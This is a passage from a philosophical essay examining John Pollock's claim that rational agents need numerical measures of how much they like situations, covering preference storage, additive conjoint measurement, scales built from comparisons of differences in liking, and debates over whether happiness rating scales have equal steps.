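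The agent could fill the gaps by also storing some comparisons between combinations. Suppose adding the same feature to two combinations never changes which one the agent prefers. A few stored comparisons may then imply many others. For example, if each feature matters more than all the less important ones together, 30 comparisons are enough to rank all 1.07 billion combinations of 30 features.

Other rankings need far more comparisons. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko, 2011) is about ranking events by probability, but the same mathematics applies to features whose values are positive and add. Chevyrev and his colleagues prove that for some rankings of the combinations of n features, the number of indispensable comparisons is at least the (n+1)th Fibonacci number. (In the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and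 so on, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it.) That is 1,346,269 comparisons for 30 features and about 1.6 × 10³¹ for 150, even though 150 numbers are enough to generate any ranking of this kind.

Pollock is therefore right that numbers can save an enormous amount of space for an agent that must trade off many features. But he goes too far in treating every preference ranking as impossibly large, because an agent whose preferences follow a simple rule, or one that can leave many outcomes unranked, could store its preferences without numbers.

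### Numbers as a way of storing a ranking

An agent might also store numbers that represent only a ranking. Suppose it likes having both ice cream and music best, then ice cream alone, then music alone, then neither. Values of 4 for ice cream and 3 for music produce this ranking, but so do 4 and 1. Chevyrev and colleagues note that many numerical assignments can represent the same ranking of combinations. If the agent has only the ranking, the choice between 3 and 1 for music is arbitrary.

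But it can change which plan has the higher average, as rating a day at home 6 instead of 4 did. So even if we found numbers in an agent's memory, we wouldn't yet know whether the differences between them represented differences in liking. The numbers might just be a convenient way to store a ranking in less space.

Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, asks whether the mind's basic evaluative states are like desires, each directed at a single thing, or like preferences, which compare things. Pollock's argument would favour the first view, because its entries each attach a value to a single thing. Schulz argues that neither computational efficiency nor the structure of rational choice theory can settle the question. He thinks there is some reason to favour preferences, because they make it easier to explain certain observed patterns in people's decisions.

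Cyclic preferences seem to favour his view. The encyclopedia describes someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive, box 2 to box 3 because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colours seem equally attractive to her. She couldn't have these preferences if she had one number for each box and always preferred the higher number, because the numbers would have to fall from box 1 to box 2, from box 2 to box 3, and again from box 3 to box 1.

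But someone with numerical values can have cyclic preferences if she overlooks small differences. Suppose her values for the balls are as follows:

| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Box 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Suppose also that she compares the boxes colour by colour and doesn't notice differences smaller than 1. When she compares boxes 1 and 2, she notices only the difference in red balls and prefers box 1. She notices only the green balls when she compares boxes 2 and 3, and only the blue when she compares boxes 3 and 1. She ends up with the cycle even though the boxes have the same total value, so a cycle like this doesn't show that her mind stores preferences instead of numbers.

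The storage argument is more persuasive for artificial agents than for people. Pollock mainly claims that one could build an agent with an evaluative database, and he notes that letting such an agent read its own numbers would be easy. He makes the weaker claim that it is hard to see how any sophisticated agent could work otherwise. Even if he is right, people might manage with incomplete preferences that they work out only when they have to choose. He suggests that people represent amounts of liking without numbers, much as they can see that one line is twice as long as another. Saving space is only indirect evidence for this psychological claim.

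### Deriving numbers from a ranking of combinations

Pollock says that an agent with only a ranking can't calculate the rank of a combination from the ranks of its parts, because it can't add ranks. This is true when the agent ranks only single features, but a ranking of combinations contains more information. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that such a ranking can be enough to build a cardinal scale, without gambles or judgements about amounts of liking. Their method is called additive conjoint measurement.

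Take two features that come in degrees, such as the size of a bowl of ice cream and the amount of sauce on it. Let a, b and c be sizes and p, q and r amounts of sauce, so that "ap" is a bowl of size a with amount p. The usual conditions are:

- **Order.** The agent can compare any two combinations, and its preferences never form a cycle.
- **Independence.** Its preference between two sizes is the same whatever the amount of sauce, and its preference between two amounts is the same whatever the size.
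- **Double cancellation.** If it likes aq at least as much as bp, and br at least as much as cq, then it likes ar at least as much as cp.
- **Solvability.** For any change in size, some change in the amount of sauce exactly makes up for it, and vice versa. Later versions require this only within the available range.
- **No infinite differences.** Enough equal steps in size or sauce will eventually add up to more than any given difference.

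Both features must also matter to the agent. If all these conditions hold, there are numbers f for sizes and g for amounts of sauce such that the agent likes ap at least as much as bq exactly when f(a) + g(p) is at least f(b) + g(q). One can change the zero of each scale separately, but any change of unit must apply to both.

Double cancellation follows from addition. The first comparison means that f(a) + g(q) is at least f(b) + g(p), and the second means that f(b) + g(r) is at least f(c) + g(q). Adding the two inequalities and cancelling f(b) and g(q), which appear on both sides, shows that f(a) + g(r) is at least f(c) + g(p).

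A small example shows how the numbers come out. Suppose a bowl can be small, medium or large, and either plain or with sauce. The agent ranks the six combinations like this, from best to worst:

1. large with sauce
2. large plain and medium with sauce, equally
3. medium plain and small with sauce, equally
4. small plain

Because the agent is indifferent between a medium plain bowl and a small one with sauce, adding sauce must be worth as much as going from small to medium. Because it is indifferent between a large plain bowl and a medium one with sauce, adding sauce must also be worth as much as going from medium to large. The two steps in size are therefore equal. If we call each step 1 and the small plain bowl 0, we get:

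| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| With sauce | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The agent measures each difference in liking by comparing it with the difference the sauce makes. Doubling these numbers and adding 4 would give the earlier values of 4 for ice cream and 6 for ice cream with sauce.

The two ties are essential. If the agent always preferred a larger bowl, with or without sauce, we would know only that each step in size was worth more than the sauce. The first step might be worth twice as much as the sauce and the second 200 times as much. Solvability prevents this ambiguity by guaranteeing enough ties. The example is too small to test double cancellation properly, because the test requires at least three levels of both features.

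Features that are simply present or absent don't provide the fine gradations that the method needs, so we have to check directly whether any additive numbers fit the ranking. None fit in the pickle case, because the agent prefers having a pickle only when there is no ice cream, which violates independence. Independence is a substantial requirement in other fields too. *de Finetti Lattices and Magog Triangles* (2019) describes its use in voting theory, where it means that a voter's preferences about some proposals don't depend on what happens to the others.

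Chevyrev and colleagues report that with five or more features, some rankings satisfy independence but still can't be represented by adding up a number for each feature. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg discovered the exact condition for such numbers to exist, which is that no set of strict preferences has each feature equally often among the better options and the worse ones. Suppose an agent prefers sauce and cherries to sauce and nuts, but prefers nuts and a wafer to cherries and a wafer. The two better options together contain sauce, cherries, nuts and a wafer once each, and so do the two worse options. If values added, the two totals would be equal, but the agent's preferences require the better options to have the higher total. Independence rules out this simple case, but with five or more features it doesn't rule out every case that involves more preferences.

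When the conditions hold, conjoint measurement gives numbers that add, but they may not be the agent's degrees of liking. Sauce may improve every spoonful, so that a large bowl gains more from it than a small one. Suppose the agent's real degrees of liking are these:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| With sauce | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Here sauce doubles the value of each bowl instead of adding a fixed amount. The ranking is the same as before, including the ties, so conjoint measurement would still give the numbers from 0 to 3. Averaging those numbers could lead the agent to choose the wrong plan. In the first table, an even chance of a large bowl with sauce or a small plain one is worth 1.5, less than the 2 for a guaranteed medium bowl with sauce. In the second table, the gamble is worth 4.5, more than the 4 for the guaranteed bowl.

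The agent couldn't tell which table is right by ranking these six bowls any further. But it could if it were able to judge whether its liking would increase more from a medium plain bowl to a large one than from a small one to a medium one. In the first table the two increases are equal, and in the second the increase from medium to large is twice the increase from small to medium.

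## Building a scale from comparisons of differences in liking

Pollock thought people could answer the question about the bowls by introspection. In *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995), he based a cardinal measure on comparisons between differences in liking.

### Four remembered situations

In the proposal, as Hitchcock reports it, a person considers four situations she has been in, and compares how much more she liked a than b with how much more she liked c than d. For example, the walker might remember a clear day on the ridge (a), a quiet day at home (b), lunch with her sister (c) and a morning at the bus stop (d). She asks whether the gap in liking between the ridge and home was larger than the gap between the lunch and the bus stop.

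Such a comparison is harder to make by introspection than a ranking, but she doesn't have to put a number on any of the four days or say how much larger one gap is than the other.

If all the evidence is of this kind, a statement such as "a dry hike is worth 10" has no meaning on its own. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) make this point about measuring preference in general in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. In their view, we can interpret statements about preferences and choices directly, but a number has meaning only through a theory that connects it to preferences and choices.

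The walker couldn't store all her comparisons, because a hundred remembered situations have 4,950 gaps between them, which form more than 12 million pairs. Pollock's argument about storage therefore counts against an agent that keeps a list of comparisons, but not against one that makes comparisons as needed and stores the resulting numbers.

### Choices that need only one comparison

Suppose one plan leads to a or d with equal probability, and another leads to b or c with equal probability. Then

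½L(a) + ½L(d) > ½L(b) + ½L(c) exactly when L(a) − L(b) > L(c) − L(d).

The agent can therefore choose between any two plans of this kind by comparing two gaps. The choice between staying at home and going on a hike with an even chance of rain is a special case, in which b and c are both a day at home.

With other probabilities, ranking the outcomes may not be enough to choose a plan. Davidson and colleagues imagine a congressman named Wright who has introduced a bill to fund schools, with a clause that denies money to districts that practise racial discrimination. He thinks the full bill has one chance in three of passing, but that it would certainly pass without the clause. He likes the full bill best, then the weakened bill, then defeat. If his liking for the weakened bill is halfway between his liking for the other two, he can give the three outcomes the values 2, 1 and 0. Pressing for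 the full bill then has an expected value of ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 2 = ⅔, and accepting the weakened bill has an expected value of 1.

Wright should accept the weakened bill as long as the gap in liking between it and the full bill is less than twice the gap between defeat and the weakened bill. If the first gap feels no larger than the second, he can accept at once. Otherwise, he has to find out whether it is more than twice as large.

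### From comparisons to a scale

Economists studied comparisons like these long before Pollock. In 1926 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch stated axioms for comparing positions and for comparing changes from one position to another. Oskar Lange argued in 1934 that anyone who can rank both has a utility scale on which only the unit and zero are arbitrary. His argument was incomplete, because a ranking of changes doesn't by itself guarantee that two successive changes add up to the whole change. The mathematician Franz Alt gave a full set of conditions in 1936.

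Suppes and Muriel Winet published another set in 1955. The version that became standard appeared in 1971, in a textbook on measurement by David Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky. Pollock's own assumptions are in a footnote that Hitchcock cites but does not spell out, so they may differ from these:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can compare any two gaps, and her comparisons never form a cycle. Gaps that are equal to the same gap are equal to each other. |
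| Sign reversal | If going from b up to a is a larger gain than going from d up to c, then going from a back to b is a larger loss than going from c back to d. |
| Adding adjacent gaps | If the gap from b up to a is at least as large as the gap from e up to d, and the gap from c up to b is at least as large as the gap from f up to e, then the gap from c up to a is at least as large as the gap from f up to d. |
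| Solvability | If one gap is larger than another, some situation marks off a copy of the smaller gap inside the larger one, starting from either end. |
| Archimedean condition | However small a gap is, only a finite number of copies of it fit inside any other gap. |

If all five conditions hold, there is a scale L such that the gap from b up to a is at least as large as the gap from d up to c exactly when L(a) − L(b) is at least L(c) − L(d). Any other scale that fits has the form xL + y, where x is positive, so the scale is cardinal.

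The agent can measure liking much as one measures a table with a short rod. She picks a small difference in liking as her unit and lays copies of it end to end, starting from a wet hike. Suppose she reaches a dry hike after exactly ten copies and passes a day at home between the sixth and seventh copies. If she sets the unit at 1 and the wet hike at 0, a dry hike is worth 10 and a day at home is worth between 6 and 7. A smaller unit would narrow that range. Every scale that fits her comparisons must give all the copies the same size, so she can change only that size and the starting number.

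This method doesn't use probabilities. Davidson and colleagues point out that scales based on gambles tie value to probability. They think it would be far more natural to find out how much an agent values things first, then bring in the probabilities when she has to decide. They see no obvious reason why being rational about degrees of preference should matter only under uncertainty. Measuring value first suits Pollock's agent, which needs its likabilities before it can calculate an average.

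### What goes wrong without each condition

No numbers can represent a cycle of gaps, and an agent who used such comparisons to choose would contradict herself. Suppose she judges that a − b is larger than c − d, that c − d is larger than e − f, and that e − f is larger than a − b. By the rule for even chances, she would have these preferences:

- an even chance of a or d over an even chance of b or c
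- an even chance of c or f over an even chance of d or e
- an even chance of e or b over an even chance of f or a

Suppose someone offers her one of these three choices at random. Whether she always takes the option she prefers or always takes the other one, she has one chance in six of each of the six situations. Her comparisons would therefore commit her to preferring one gamble to another with the same chances of the same situations.

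Sign reversal fails if an agent judges gains and losses by different standards. For example, going from a wet hike to a day at home might feel to her like a larger gain than going from home to a dry hike, which puts home nearer to the dry hike on the scale. But going from a dry hike to a day at home might also feel like a larger loss than going from home to a wet hike, which contradicts the first comparison by putting home nearer to the wet hike.

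Differences between numbers add, so differences in liking must add too if numbers are to represent them. Suppose the walker gains more by going from a wet hike to a day at home than from a dull party to a good film, and more by going from the day at home to a dry hike than from the film to a concert. Then she must also gain more by going from the wet hike to the dry one than from the party to the concert. If she felt the reverse, no set of numbers could represent all three comparisons.

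When solvability fails, there may still be numbers that fit the agent's comparisons, but very different sets of numbers can fit equally well. For example, an agent who knows only three situations can say that home is closer in liking to a dry hike than to a wet one. If the wet hike is at 0 and the dry hike is at 10, home could be at 5.1 or 9.9.

The Archimedean condition rules out infinitely large gaps. Davidson and colleagues mention being eaten by a tiger, which someone might think infinitely worse than missing a large sum of money. If it were, any chance of being eaten, however small, would outweigh every ordinary benefit of a hike. Most people don't behave as if death were infinitely bad. They accept slightly more danger on the road for a pleasant day, although someone who did think death infinitely bad might do the same if she ignored small risks. The condition is a bigger problem for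 people who believe in a supreme good that nothing else compares with.

### Finding a place for a day at home

Halving a difference in liking is often easier than counting how many copies of a small difference fit into it. Suppose a dry hike is worth 10 to the walker and a wet one 0. If the chance of a dry hike is 0.7, the hike has an expected value of 7. We don't yet know how much she likes a day at home. For simplicity, let the dry hike, the wet hike and the day at home each be a particular day that she remembers and thinks typical.

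She judges that the gap in liking between the wet hike and home is larger than the gap between home and the dry hike. Home is therefore worth between 5 and 10, which doesn't tell her whether to go. If she had judged the first gap to be smaller, home would have been worth less than 5 and she could have decided to go right away.

She now looks for situations that fall halfway between others:

| Situation | Position | Likability | Compared with home | Home is worth |
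|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hike in light drizzle | Halfway between the wet hike and the dry one | 5 | She likes home more | Between 5 and 10 |
| A concert | Halfway between the drizzly hike and the dry one | 7.5 | She likes home less | Between 5 and 7.5 |
| A swim | Halfway between the drizzly hike and the concert | 6.25 | She likes home less | Between 5 and 6.25 |

The hike's score of 7 is above this range, so she should go.

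The drizzly hike only confirms what she had already worked out about home, but she needs it to find the other two situations. She can then place home using ordinary preferences, such as liking it less than the swim. She can use the same situations to place a lunch or an afternoon in the garden without comparing any more gaps. If she kept halving the range, ten halvings in all would locate something to within about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 10.

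Halving a gap requires a situation midway between its two ends, which the theorem does not require. If an agent's only situations were worth 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, she could copy any smaller gap inside a larger one, as solvability requires, but she would find nothing halfway between 0 and 5. She would have to count steps instead.

### When a range of scales is enough

A person can make only a finite number of comparisons, and they will usually fit many different scales. What matters for a choice is whether all those scales favour the same plan. With home somewhere between 5 and 6.25, the walker can already decide in most kinds of weather:

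| Chance that the hike is dry | What she should do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.625 | Hike |
| Between 0.5 and 0.625 | Not yet determined |
| Below 0.5 | Stay at home |

Even in the middle row, she may have no reason to think any harder. If the chance of a dry hike is 0.55, the hike is worth 5.5. She could lose at most 0.5 by staying at home, if home is worth only 5, and at most 0.75 by going. Half a point is a twentieth of the gap between a wet hike and a dry one, so she might reasonably just stay at home.

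She can also reach the same decision without situations that fall exactly halfway. Suppose the drizzly hike is no more than halfway from the wet hike to the dry one, the concert is no more than halfway from the drizzly hike to the dry one, and the swim is no more than halfway from the drizzly hike to the concert. Then the drizzly hike is worth at most 5, the concert at most 7.5 and the swim at most 6.25. If she likes home less than the swim, home is worth less than 6.25 and the hike is still the better choice.

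She has to compare the plans on each scale that fits, not by their separate ranges across all the scales. In this version, the swim and the day at home could each be worth 5.5 or 6, so their ranges overlap. But the swim has the higher number on every scale that fits, because she likes it more.

An artificial agent could do this even for plans with many outcomes. Each comparison of gaps is a linear inequality, such as L(home) − L(wet hike) > L(dry hike) − L(home), and a plan's expected likability is a weighted sum of the same L values. Once the agent has fixed the unit and the zero, it can use linear programming, a standard method for such problems, to find the largest and smallest amounts by which one plan's expected likability could exceed another's. If the smallest amount is positive, the agent can choose the first plan.

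The same calculation would show whether the agent's comparisons fit any scale at all. This check is necessary because, when the set of situations is finite, no finite list of conditions like ordering, sign reversal and addition can guarantee a fit in every case, as the logician Dana Scott and Suppes proved in 1958. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming solvability, which usually requires a great many situations.

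### Can people meet the conditions?

If the assumptions Hitchcock doubts resemble the standard conditions, solvability seems an obvious one to doubt. The proposal concerns situations a person has actually been in, and she may not remember one that falls halfway in liking between a drizzly hike and a dry one.

Pollock could point out that a person has been in far more situations than she has had outings. How much she likes her situation changes from minute to minute, so a single hike may have taken her through hundreds of situations. But she can compare only those she remembers well enough, and she has probably forgotten most of them.

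She could also fill the gaps with imagined situations. If the swim is slightly too good, she can imagine the same swim in colder water. This gives her as many situations as she likes, but she has to predict her feelings, and people make errors in such predictions.

Equality is a more difficult problem. Suppose the walker can't tell two gaps apart unless they differ by more than 1 point. She will judge a gap of 4 equal to one of 4.7, and a gap of 4.7 equal to one of 5.4, but she will judge 5.4 larger than 4. This violates the ordering condition, which requires gaps that are equal to the same gap to be equal to each other.

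Davidson and colleagues discuss a similar case, a long series of alternatives in which nobody can detect a difference in value between neighbours, but the first is clearly better than the last. They reply that someone who believed all the neighbours to be equal in value would trade the first for the last through a series of even swaps. To be rational, she must hold that at least one pair of neighbours differs in value, even if she can't detect the difference. Likewise, the walker can take "I can't tell these gaps apart" to mean that the gaps are close in size rather than equal.

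She may then be able to tell them apart indirectly. She can't distinguish the gaps of 4 and 4.7 directly, but the gap of 5.4 feels larger than the gap of 4 and doesn't feel larger than the gap of 4.7. She can infer that the gap of 4.7 is larger than the gap of 4.

If she treats gaps as equal whenever she can't tell them apart, the errors build up as she halves. With a threshold of 1 point, the drizzly hike could be anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5, the concert between about 6.8 and 8.3, and the swim between about 5.1 and 7.4. So knowing that she likes home less than the swim no longer shows that she should go on a hike worth 7. For that conclusion to hold, she would have to notice whenever two gaps differ by more than about two-thirds of a point, or one-fifteenth of the gap between a wet hike and a dry one.

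To be safe, she could use only situations that fall noticeably short of halfway. The swim would then certainly be worth less than 6.25. But with a threshold of 1 point, no swim worth more than about 5.1 would qualify, so this would help her only if home were worth less than about 5.1.

Davidson and colleagues require that she can compare any two gaps only within a given set of alternatives, so we can leave out whatever doesn't compare with the rest. Without that limit, this requirement may also seem excessive. They ask, for example, whether it makes sense to say that the Venus de Milo is better or worse than *Don Giovanni*.

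An agent choosing among all its plans can't always compare differences in liking, because one plan may bring relief from toothache and another an evening at the opera. This is less of a problem in Pollock's theory, where the agent compares how much it liked two whole situations rather than the merits of dentistry and music. If the agent still can't compare some differences, it can leave those judgements out and work with a wider range of scales.

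Failures of sign reversal and addition are harder to deal with. If the walker's answer depends on whether she thinks of a change as a gain or a loss, no scale fits both answers, so adding scales to the range doesn't help. She has to withdraw one of the answers or treat the two gaps as too close in size to rank. The second option is reasonable when the gaps are nearly equal, but if her answers conflict strongly and often, she may have no stable degree of liking to measure.

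Hitchcock's doubt is therefore justified if the aim is a single, exact scale, because solvability and exact equality are demanding requirements for someone relying on memory. They matter much less for choosing between a few plans, where a handful of clear, consistent comparisons may be enough.

### What makes two gaps equal?

Some philosophers have thought it impossible to build such a scale. Ralph Barton Perry held in the 1920s that we can call one interest more intense than another but can't say that successive increases in intensity are equal. His standard for measurement was physical work. Lifting twelve pounds by one foot takes as much work as lifting six pounds by two feet, and we can say so because twelve pounds is twice six and two feet is twice one. C. I. Lewis similarly held that we can rank pleasures by intensity but can't measure the interval between two of them.

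Davidson and colleagues trace such views to the mistaken belief that we can measure only quantities that add up when we combine things, as weights do. The temperature of a mixture of two liquids is rarely the sum of their temperatures, but we can still measure temperature. They also cite longitude, which we can measure even though its zero at Greenwich is a convention.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks measurement requires a natural zero or a way of adding pleasures together, but it doesn't explain what makes two differences in liking equal. Differences in longitude are equal when they correspond to equal angles, which we can measure independently, but we have no independent measure of liking.

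The philosopher Adrian Piper raises this question in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, about the French economist Maurice Allais's claim that a person has a cardinal scale on which increments of utility they deem equivalent have the same size. Piper objects that Allais never explains how or why two increments count as equivalent. She makes the same objection to Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, who treated just noticeable differences in sensation as equal steps.

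As an example, Allais asked whether you would prefer inheriting $100 million over $10,000 more strongly than $10,000 over $1,000. Almost everyone would say yes without hesitation, and he took this as proof that equivalent psychological increments are real. Piper replies that the argument works only if monetary value is equivalent to psychological value, which Allais assumes without defending.

Her criticism of the example is fair. The upper gap is $99,990,000 and the lower one is $9,000, so a person could answer by comparing the sums without consulting their feelings. The person also only has to judge which gap is larger, so a confident answer doesn't show that they could recognise two equal gaps.

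A better example could avoid the assumption about money. Suppose a woman needs exactly $50,000 for an operation and has no other way to pay for it. She would probably say that going from $40,000 to $50,000 matters more to her than going from $10,000 to $30,000, even though the second change adds twice as much money and triples what she has. She must have compared what the money would do for her, because subtracting the sums or taking their ratio would have given the opposite answer.

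The best reply to Piper's general question is that "equal" needs no separate explanation once we have "larger". Two gaps are equal when neither is larger than the other and any third gap larger than one is also larger than the other. Likewise, we call two weights on a balance equal when neither tips the scale and they behave alike against every other weight, without first having to say what equal weights have in common. The definition would be empty if the agent compared gaps haphazardly, but if the comparisons satisfy the five conditions, they determine which gaps are equal.

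Piper could ask what entitles us to take "larger gap" as basic in this reply. But anyone who trusts people to rank situations by introspection already takes "likes more" as basic, and it would be arbitrary to accept one kind of introspective judgement and dismiss the other in advance. Those who distrust both kinds can use Ramsey's definition of equal differences, which is based on the bets a person would accept.

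Wedgwood understands utility as a measure of how strongly an agent prefers some prospects to others. He contrasts this with a view described by Lara Buchak, on which utility may be a real mental state that preferences merely help us discover. Pollock's situation-liking is closer to the view Buchak describes, because the feeling comes first and the comparisons are evidence of it. So a person could be wrong about which of two differences in liking was larger, much as she could misremember which of two rooms was hotter.

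If so, something in the mind should come in amounts. Evaluativism, which Carruthers (2023) compares with a rival view, provides a candidate. It holds that the pleasant or unpleasant quality of a feeling represents value as an analogue magnitude, meaning that a greater amount of something represents more value, without numerals. The rival view treats the same quality as a command of graded strength, such as "more of this!", so it too allows for degrees.

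Neither view guarantees that people can compare the gaps accurately. People's sense of number is also rough, and they can tell 10 dots from 20 much more easily than 110 from 120. If introspection has the same weakness, the walker may underestimate the gap between two very good days relative to the gap between two mediocre ones. Studies in Pham (2015) raise a further doubt, because they suggest that valuations based on feeling tend to be more ordinal than those based on thinking.

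## How well people can judge differences in liking

The people Hitchcock consulted could readily say how good they felt on a scale of 1 to 10, and Pollock remarks that psychologists often get consistent answers to such questions. But consistent ratings can still have steps of very different sizes. Each whole-number step on the Richter scale for earthquakes is a tenfold increase in the size of the tremor. If the walker rated her feelings that way, the step from 8 to 9 would be ten times as large as the step from 7 to 8.

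### Are the steps on a happiness scale equal?

Economists have argued about whether the steps between ratings are equal because they use surveys of happiness and life satisfaction. They add up people's ratings to say that one country is happier on average than another, which makes sense only if the steps are equal. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, examine when such ratings can show which of two groups is happier on average, and conclude that this requires strong conditions.

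Suppose half the people in one town rate their happiness 3 and the other half 10, while everyone in a second town answers 7. The second town has the higher average, 7 to 6.5. But if people's real happiness were the square of their ratings, the first town would be ahead, 54.5 to 49. The first town's ratings are spread out like the possible outcomes of a risky hike, while the second town's are all the same, like a certain day at home. Stretching the scale couldn't reverse the result if half the first town answered 4 and half 8, while half the second answered 5 and half 9, because the second town's lower and upper halves would both be happier than the first's.

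Bond and Lang also point out that people who give the same answer may not feel the same. Fabian et al. (2024) treat this as a separate argument from the one about unequal steps. They explain why economists can't avoid the problem of unequal steps just by using ordered probit, a statistical method designed for ranked answers. Ordered probit assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve, which already implies equal steps if people's ratings follow a bell curve too.

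In 2022 the economists Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald described ratings of feelings as invented numbers with no real scale behind them, but found that the ratings predict what people do. In surveys that followed people in three countries for many years, the worse people rated their feelings about a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave. The relationship was close to a straight line.

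Equal steps should produce a straight line if each step down adds the same amount to the chance of leaving, but unequal steps could produce the same line. The lower steps might be larger, while people who are already unhappy might need a larger change in feeling for the same rise in their chance of leaving.

The philosopher Michael Plant defends the usual practice in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (2024). He compares people's rating scales to measuring sticks, which could be bent or differ in length, and thinks we should ask whether they are bent enough to change our conclusions. After reviewing the evidence, he finds that plausible corrections would change very few conclusions. At worst, women might turn out to be happier than men instead of the reverse, and some countries might move slightly in the rankings.

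Plant also argues that equal steps are the rational way to use such a scale. People who answer a question usually want to be understood, and if nobody has said what the numbers mean, equal steps are the obvious guess for both speaker and listener. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* adds a similar proposal about the ends of the scale, that people take 10 to mean the greatest happiness anyone actually feels.

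This is a plausible account of what people try to do when they answer. To succeed, however, they must be able to tell when two differences in feeling are equal, and Hitchcock questions whether they can. Plant assumes that happiness is a quantity, which he says amounts to saying that people can be more or less happy. But that implies only that levels of happiness can be ranked, not that the differences between them can be compared.

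The walker's problem is easier than the economist's because her 7 only has to mean the same as her own 7 last year, not the same as her neighbour's. But it is also harder, because she may be relying on a few memories, whereas Plant notes that random errors cancel out in a large survey. If each of her ratings is typically off by 1 point, the average of 25 ratings is off by about 0.2. Averaging more ratings won't correct her scale if equal steps on it don't represent equal differences in liking.

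### How much a slight bend matters

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) report new experiments that examined in several ways how people use rating scales. Many people used the scales linearly or nearly so, and extreme departures were rare. Differences in how individuals used the scales had little to do with anything else the researchers knew about them.

To describe how bent a scale is, Kaiser and Lepinteur look at the real sizes of its steps, expressed as shares of the whole scale:

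C = (standard deviation of the step sizes) / (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. For a scale with K points, the largest possible standard deviation is √(K − 2) / (K − 1).

Suppose the walker rates a wet hike 1, a day at home 3 and a dry hike 5 on a five-point scale. In terms of how much she actually likes the outcomes, each of the two lower steps is 20% of the scale and each of the two upper steps is 30%. The standard deviation of the step sizes is 0.05 and the largest possible value is about 0.43, so C is about 0.12, which is a mild bend. But a day at home is actually 40% of the way from the wet hike to the dry one, compared with 50% based on her ratings. If the chance of dry weather is 0.45, she should go, although the hike's expected rating is 2.8 and home's is 3.

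Kaiser and Lepinteur also reran the analyses in 73 published papers on well-being, which contain about 28,000 estimates. They asked whether bending the scale could change the sign of an estimate, for example by making unemployment seem good for people. A plausible bend could reverse about a quarter of the estimates, and any bend could reverse about 60%. The most precise estimates were much harder to reverse.

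Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people's ratings show fairly reliably that unemployment is bad and income is good, but are less reliable for comparing the sizes of these effects. Even a plausible bend in the rating scale can greatly change the estimate of how much income would make up for losing a job. The walker's choice also depends on comparing sizes, in her case of two gaps, and a slight bend affects that comparison.

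Plant accepts that no such test can give certainty, because nobody can measure a feeling objectively. He criticises an earlier attempt that checked life satisfaction against mental health scores, because someone who doubts one subjective scale has no reason to trust another.

### Lines, areas and quick judgements

Pollock later gave a different explanation of how people could have a cardinal measure without numbers. We can see that one line is much longer than another, or only a little longer, and sometimes that it is twice as long. He says we do this with analogue representations, in which something in the mind that varies in amount stands for a quantity. On this view, someone who judges a line to be a foot and a half long is comparing it with a remembered ruler, and could have judged it to be one and a half times as long as the ruler before she knew any units.

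People can also do a kind of arithmetic with these representations. Pollock imagines drawing three irregular shapes on a board and asking someone to draw a fourth whose area is the average of theirs. She could do this roughly by eye, although calculating the answer would be very difficult. He attributes such abilities to "quick and inflexible" (Q&I) modules, which are special-purpose mental processes. One of them lets a fielder predict where a baseball will go without working out a parabola, but it works only if nothing is in the way. If the ball hits a tree, the fielder has to wait and see its new path.

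Pollock suggests that people compare plans in the same way. They consider the possible results, with a rough sense of how probable and likable each one is, and then "mush them all together" into an overall evaluation. He thinks this process computes an expected value, though not a very exact one.

The comparison with areas shows how such a process could be useful and still biased. Experiments on perception suggest that apparent area grows more slowly than real area, roughly as real area to the power 0.7. A shape with twice the area then looks only about 1.6 times as large. If the three shapes have areas of 1, 4 and 16 square centimetres, someone who averages their apparent sizes will draw a shape of about 6 square centimetres, although the true average is 7.

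We can discover this error because we can measure the shapes. But if the walker's sense of how much she liked a day grows too slowly at the top of the scale, she can't find out, because she has no separate way to measure how much she liked it.

Pollock would reply that rulers depend on unaided judgement too. A ruler is useful only if it keeps its length when we move it, and we can't establish that all our rulers are rigid by measuring them with rulers. This is a fair point about where measurement starts, but we have since compared rulers made of wood, steel and glass, and found that they agree with one another and with the time light takes to cover a distance. The walker can check whether her comparisons of likings are consistent with one another, but she has little else to check them against.

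The walker has one advantage over the person drawing the shapes, because she wants to know about the feeling itself, whereas an impression of a shape's area is only a guide to its real area. If a second hour of sunshine adds less to her pleasure than the first, that isn't an error in her judgement. She can make an error only when she judges how strong the feeling was, or remembers it.

If a quick process does the averaging, as Pollock proposes, the walker doesn't have to introspect exactly how much she likes each outcome. She only has to notice how much she likes the plan as a whole. But we then need some reason to think that the process is averaging and not doing something else.

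Some evidence suggests that errors in judging how much we like things don't always average out. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the attractiveness of a gamble from 0 to 20. One group rated a gamble with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9, and otherwise nothing, at 9.4 on average. Another group rated the same gamble, but with a loss of 5 cents if they didn't win, at 14.9 on average, even though it is plainly worse. The likely explanation is that $9 seems more impressive next to a loss of 5 cents.

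People who saw both gambles together would presumably notice this and prefer the first. That fits Pollock's theory. As Hitchcock explains it, a rational agent lets reasoning overrule its quick processes. But to overrule a quick evaluation of a hike, the walker would have to do the averaging herself, and for that she would need to work out the likabilities, which the quick process was supposed to make unnecessary.

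### Asking for ratios and asking for differences

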